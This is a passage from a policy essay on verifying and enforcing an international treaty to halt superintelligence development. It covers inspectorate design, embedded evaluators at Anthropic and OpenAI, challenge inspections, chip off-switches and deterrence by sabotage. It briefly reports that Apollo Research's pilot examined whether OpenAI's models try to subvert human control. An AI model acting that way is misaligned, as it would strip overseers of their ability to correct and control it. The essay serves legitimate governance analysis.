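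Under the draft treaty, only council members would fund the organisation, and they would adopt its budget by consensus. Poorer countries would not have to pay for monitoring the richest programmes, which seems fair. But either the United States or China could cut off the inspectorate's funding by refusing to approve a budget. A rule keeping the previous year's budget in force until the council agrees on a new one would reduce this risk.

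### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two AI companies let outside evaluators work on their premises. This led to disputes over access, redaction and publication, which an inspectorate for government AI projects would also face.

Anthropic gave six METR evaluators employee-like access, including company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For its first large assessment, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for just over eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that they held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

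Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it could redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much redaction can matter. METR could publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers.

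METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much they have to take on trust. METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

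OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations in November, with protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. One organisation would spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal tests of its models' behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that the access fell short of the promise.

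*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the most ambitious of the four pilots, in which six people would spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control. By 4 December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the work so much that it might not reach a firm conclusion (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

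The public knows about this dispute partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. An inspectorate should have the same right. Even if its detailed findings stayed secret, it could publish what it asked to see and what the state withheld. The dispute is also a good reason to define the scope of inspections in the treaty.

### A company's consent and a state's

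Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which could disqualify an accountant from auditing a firm. Both objections are fair, and the first also applies to inspectors in a sovereign state. But a company's consent differs from a state's in ways that make the first objection stronger in some respects and weaker in others.

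A company that agrees to admit evaluators knows that a government could compel it to. Customers and investors can also punish a company that shuts evaluators out, and its employees can leave and complain, whereas a government can imprison an official who tells outside evaluators what they missed. Anthropic's decision to admit METR is therefore weak evidence that an army would admit any evaluators.

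A state's consent to inspection may be firmer than a company's once it is given. Evaluators work at a company by invitation, so the company can narrow their work after it begins. A treaty would fix the inspectors' rights for as long as the state remained a party. If inspections were reciprocal, a government that shut out foreign inspectors could expect to lose access to its rival's sites, whereas METR has no comparable access to withhold from Anthropic.

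Redaction is a bigger problem when rival states inspect each other, because the report's reader is also the competitor. Anthropic removed evidence to keep it from competitors, but the public still received METR's judgement. China would probably not accept a report on an American site if the US government had deleted most of the best evidence. A neutral inspectorate could see the evidence and publish only its judgement, but both governments would have to trust it a great deal.

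### Guardrails on the inspectorate

An inspectorate would need protection from spies, including those on its own staff. The draft treaty bars inspectors from taking data away and requires logs of who has looked at what. American and Chinese inspectors approve each monitored training run together, so each can also watch the other.

If the technical body stored all the copies of models that it can request in one place, a single break-in could expose models from many countries. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole a key METR had for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an inspectorate would have to withstand national intelligence agencies. Keeping the copies in sealed equipment at the inspected site, as in Cankaya's design, would be safer.

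Capture is harder to notice. Inspectors who depend on their hosts for access may avoid awkward questions, so an inspectorate could rotate them between countries and have a second team repeat some of their work. The draft treaty gives its Director-General a similar reason for caution, because either the United States or China could block a second term, though dismissal would require both to agree. A single, longer term would remove that pressure.

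Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic that states can monitor a shared institution. They observe that such institutions usually give their members enough information to show that nobody is misusing the pooled resources. Members could monitor an inspectorate this way if it opened its accounts and procedures to all of them. This would work less well under the draft treaty, because the council would choose which other countries saw sensitive information.

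Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council might also be able to disable chips remotely if nobody could verify their use. Because the council needs consensus, the United States and China could each block the other from disabling its chips. A third country would have no such protection if the two agreed to switch off its data centres. Requiring a vote of all members or the approval of an independent court would protect smaller states but would slow the response to a real emergency.

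## What happens when a state refuses or cheats

Only governments can act on the violations that inspectors report. Suppose satellite pictures and electricity records suggest that a state has about 1,000 undeclared H100 chips in a warehouse. That many chips could exceed the MIRI draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, so other governments would have little time to get an explanation, judge it and respond.

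### From an anomaly to a penalty

The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets out most of the steps between suspecting a violation and responding to it.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence required | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Any member | A concern | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain |
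| Challenge inspection | Executive Council, by consensus | "Credible information" | 24 hours to grant access |
| Finding of a violation | Executive Council, by consensus | Not stated | None |
| Correction and penalties | Executive Council, with members applying any sanctions | A finding | None |
| Sabotage or force | Any member, with a council review afterwards | "Credible evidence" | None |

In the warehouse case, a suspicious government would ask for an explanation and tell the council it had asked. The building might simply be a cryptocurrency mine. If the explanation was unconvincing, the government could request an inspection. Once the council agreed, the inspected state would have 24 hours to open the building. Meanwhile, officials from another member could watch the site and search anyone leaving it, which should stop a convoy like the one that left the Iraqi camp in 1991. No country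 would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

The draft is less specific about what happens after the inspection. The council could require more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force, but the draft sets no deadline for correcting a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its council set one. In July 2020, that convention's council gave Syria 90 days to take several steps, including declaring the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017. Syria did not comply, and the convention's members suspended its voting rights in April 2021, four years after the attacks.

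The draft treaty also makes force easier to authorise than an inspection. An inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, while a single government with credible evidence may sabotage or bomb a site, subject to later review. The draft says that force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. If China blocked an inspection of a Chinese site, for example, the United States could not inspect it under the treaty but might be allowed to bomb it.

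It would make more sense for the standard of proof to rise with the harm a mistake would do. Suppose, using invented values, that stopping a real violation does 20 units of good. If switching off an innocent data centre for a week does 1 unit of harm, switching it off is worthwhile when the probability of a violation exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 20), or about 5%. If bombing an innocent data centre does 100 units of harm, the probability has to exceed 100 ÷ (100 + 20), or about 83%. A treaty that used one standard for both would lead states either to switch off data centres too late or to bomb them too readily.

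### Refusal and ambiguous evidence

If the penalty for refusing an inspection is lighter than the penalty for failing one, every state that cheats will refuse. A treaty can make refusal itself a violation, and Baker and colleagues add that the verifier can presume a refusing state is hiding something, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The penalty for refusing should then be about as heavy as the penalty for the suspected violation.

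Some innocent states will also refuse, because they have unrelated secrets or fear an attack. A treaty could let a state answer the presumption another way, for example by cutting power to the building, under observation, while the two sides negotiate limits on the visit. This would stop the suspected training without exposing the state's secrets.

Often the evidence will be unclear even after an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses:

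- asking for clarification, ideally through a standing commission of experts
- investigating the suspicious site or organisation more intensively than would be practical everywhere
- using more intrusive methods, up to reading the state's code directly
- switching off some or all of the state's chips while the investigation continues
- applying part of a penalty, or applying it with some probability.

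Switching off chips because of a suspected violation could be expensive. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per H100, a week's pause at a site with 10,000 of them would cost about $3.4 million, which a government could easily compensate if the suspicion proved false. Pausing China's estimated 2.7 million H100-equivalents for a week would cost about $900 million in rent, and far more in total if hospitals and banks relied on them. Precautionary pauses are therefore realistic for single sites but not for whole countries.

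Partial penalties are meant for a state that commits several violations, each too uncertain to justify a full penalty. Suppose five separate findings each have a 60% chance of being a real violation, and the council requires 95% certainty before it acts. If it judged each finding separately, it would never act, even though the chance that at least one is real would be 99% if the findings were independent. A partial penalty for each finding would remove much of the benefit of staying just below the required certainty. Innocent states would also sometimes be punished, so the penalties should be easy to reverse.

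### North Korea, Iran and the veto

In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two North Korean sites after intelligence from member states suggested the country had undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal and froze its reactors in a 1994 deal with the United States. The deal later collapsed, and in 2003 North Korea declared it had left the treaty, citing "extraordinary events".

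The United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). But the Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, 13 years after it refused an inspection, and the sanctions did not end the programme. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* takes the case as evidence that even a violated agreement can shape behaviour in the long run. It is better evidence that a determined government can continue despite legal objections.

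The Security Council veto weakened enforcement further. China and Russia vetoed stronger sanctions on North Korea in 2022, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored existing sanctions. Permanent members can veto measures against themselves or their allies, so if an AI treaty relied on the Council for enforcement, the Council could not punish the United States, China or any country that either chose to protect.

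The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was designed so that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the return of UN sanctions. They would return 30 days after a party complained of serious non-compliance unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. But Russia and China rejected the sanctions as legally invalid, and the sanctions did not get inspectors back into the bombed nuclear sites.

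An AI treaty could copy this reversed vote, so that agreed penalties would begin after a finding unless the members voted to stop them. That would avoid a long negotiation, though each country would still decide whether to apply the penalties. The treaty would also have to remove the veto over the finding that the current draft gives the accused government.

A state can also avoid penalties by withdrawing. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must destroy its large clusters of AI chips or hand them over. After it leaves, the treaty would still permit sabotage or force against it if it tries to build superintelligence. Finke recommends four months' notice, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement was catching up. Builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, and members need to be able to leave before such a site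 is ready. A longer notice period better protects the remaining members from the state that leaves, which seems more important than protection from outsiders if the agreement covers both leading powers. But a government that has decided to race is unlikely to surrender its chips to comply with a treaty it is leaving.

### Penalties short of force

Nobody has yet enforced an AI treaty, so the ratings in this table are rough judgements.

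| Means | Time to take effect | Main cost to the enforcing states | Credible against the United States or China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Days | Exposed intelligence sources | Yes, but weak |
| Loss of benefits | Weeks | Small | Only if they value the benefits |
| Sanctions and trade pressure | Months or years | Lost trade and retaliation | Partly |
| Cutting off chips and equipment | Months or years | Lost sales | Partly against China, hardly against the United States |
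| Controls built into chips | Minutes to weeks | Development and installation | Yes, if they accept them |
| Ending restraint | Weeks or months | A new race | Depends on how dangerous the race seems |
| Sabotage | Days to months | Retaliation | Uncertain |
| Military force | Hours or days | Possible war | Low |

Publicizing a violation takes little effort and needs no vote. Finke thinks that without off-switches, great powers would keep to an agreement mainly because breaking it would damage their reputations. This is not very reassuring, because reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep trading with others as an equal, and a government that breaks out of the agreement may expect to dominate them.

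Withdrawing benefits works best against countries that joined to get something, such as chips or access to advanced models. Suspending chip imports could be a severe penalty for a small state, but it would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

Cutting off chips also works slowly. It is better at limiting what a state can do in three years than at stopping what it is doing now, because the state keeps the chips it already has. The 1,000 chips in the warehouse would finish their training run even if other countries stopped exports immediately. Smuggling weakens the penalty further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025 before American authorities broke it up. At about $31,000 each, that would buy roughly 5,000 H100s, enough to reach the draft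 treaty's cap in six days.

Economic pressure may be more useful for getting a state to join. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The argument rightly recognises that China needs a reason to sign, but pressure provides one only if Beijing believes that signing will end it. An American promise to stop would therefore need to be as verifiable as a Chinese promise to slow down. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths.

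### Off-switches in the chips

Controls built into chips could work much faster than any economic penalty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests revoking the licences that chips need to keep running, or making chips deactivate themselves when they reach a compute limit. If licences lasted seven days and the verifier stopped renewing them after detecting a violation on day 20, the chips would stop running by day 27.

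The draft treaty mentions several versions of off-switches but does not require any. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres, letting either side permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could need approval from several countries to keep working. Governments could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

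If both governments have to agree to use the switch, the accused one can prevent a shutdown. If either can act alone, each can disable the other's AI in a crisis that has nothing to do with the treaty, perhaps just before an attack. A switch that temporarily stopped training but left existing services running would be less dangerous, though it would need chips that can reliably distinguish training from running those services. Hidden chips made before the treaty would probably have no switch.

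### Ending the other side's restraint

A state that discovers another cheating can respond by resuming its own programme, which requires no vote or sanctions. Arms control treaties have often ended this way. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer keep to the treaty's limits either.

The threat to resume is credible only if the honest state would rather race than wait while its rival advances. In the baseline version of Gan's model, the honest state is the leader, and it prefers to race because racing recovers strategic control worth 1.2 and adds costs and risks worth 0.8. When Gan instead assumes that racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader prefers to keep waiting even after it catches the follower cheating, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat then becomes credible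 only after about six months, when safety research during the pause has made a race more survivable.

The more convinced a government is that racing would probably be fatal, the less believable its threat to race, which is awkward for people who support a pause for that reason. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably also be worried enough to enforce the agreement. Both arguments can be true if enforcement means stopping the cheating state rather than joining the race, but a frightened government would then be more likely to consider sabotage or force.

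### Sabotage and force

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could deter a state from trying to dominate the world through AI, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks of increasing severity, from hacking and corrupting models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

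Supporters say the threat is credible because a government that expected to lose its independence might well take great risks to keep it. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely, and that they could not trust its promise not to do so.

Critics such as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threat of mutual sabotage would produce stability. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China cannot see each other's progress well, so they might miss a decisive advance, or mistake ordinary work for one and attack without cause. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out a related assumption, that outsiders can detect some level of progress and interrupt it early enough to prevent smarter-than-human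 AI. Progress may not pause at such a level.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat can deter leaders only if they already believe in it, and that better chips and algorithms would probably make deterrence temporary. It also warns of nuclear escalation but accepts that an unrestrained race would increase that risk too.

The most persuasive objection, that states can't reliably observe each other's AI development, is also an argument for monitoring. A government that can inspect a rival's data centre has less reason to bomb it because of a rumour. But inspections also reveal where data centres are, which would make a deliberate attack easier.

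To limit the use of force, the draft treaty requires a public statement of an attack's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. It forbids using an attack to change a government or take territory, and members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets the rules. A nuclear power would probably not keep that promise after foreign missiles had destroyed one of its data centres. The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The 2025 strikes also interrupted the inspections meant to reveal what Iran was doing.

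### A response that comes 50 days late

Most penalties take effect too late to stop a training run. Suppose a forbidden run takes 30 days, the verifier detects it on day 20, and governments need another 60 days to decide what to do. They respond on day 80, when the model has already existed for 50 days.

| Change | Day of response | Compared with the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 50 days late |
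| Detection on day 1 | 61 | 31 days late |
| Decision in 11 days | 31 | 1 day late |
| Detection on day 5, decision in 11 days | 16 | 14 days early |
| Automatic shutdown the day after detection | 21 | 9 days early |
| A third as many hidden chips, so the run takes 90 days | 80 | 10 days early |
| Detection 90 days before the run, during construction | 30 days before the run | 60 days early |

Even with almost perfect detection, the response comes a month late if the decision takes 60 days. The 11-day decision, which roughly follows the draft treaty, allows five days for an explanation, one for the council to order an inspection, one for access, two for the inspection and two for a finding. The draft sets time limits only for the explanation and access, so the other five days are optimistic assumptions. Even at this speed, the response comes just after the training run ends.

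Automatic shutdown solves this problem at declared sites, where inspectors can confirm that chips are off. At a hidden site, governments would do better to act before training begins. If building an undeclared data centre is itself a violation and takes four months, a verifier that notices it after one month leaves governments three months, enough for a 60-day decision. Chip tracking also helps, because a state with fewer hidden chips needs longer to finish a training run. The most drastic option would be to dismantle AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues note that a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they chose to leave existing chips in use.

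A response on day 80 could still come soon enough to restore the balance between rivals. In Gan's model, the leader would have about nine months left to restart its programme if the follower cheated at the start of the pause, and about three months if the follower cheated two years into it.

Faster verification would give a cheating state less time to benefit before it was caught. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that if verification worked almost in real time, the cheating state would have to be able to make a decisive move extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. But the complying states would need to have authorised a response in advance, because a council could not meet, hear the accused state and agree on sanctions that quickly.

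### When the model already exists

Inspectors cannot reliably confiscate a finished model. A model with 405 billion parameters would fit on a two-terabyte drive, which Baker and colleagues price at $90. A state could delete the file in front of inspectors and keep a hidden copy. If the file became public, other countries could download it too. Gomes cites research in which training on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, undermined a model's safeguards.

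The chips that run the model are easier to control than the file. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for one copy of a model this size, and the draft treaty would not require monitoring of clusters that small, so inspectors could not prevent all use. But a government would need large data centres to run thousands of copies for research or attacks on computer networks. After a violation, the council could make the state give up chips, and inspectors could check which models its remaining data centres were running. Scher and colleagues accept that such controls on inference would be more invasive than controls on training.

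Other countries might also demand a copy of the model for testing, or permission to train an equally capable one. Testing would at least show them what the model can do. Training an equivalent would remove the cheating state's advantage, but another government would then have the kind of system the agreement was meant to prevent.
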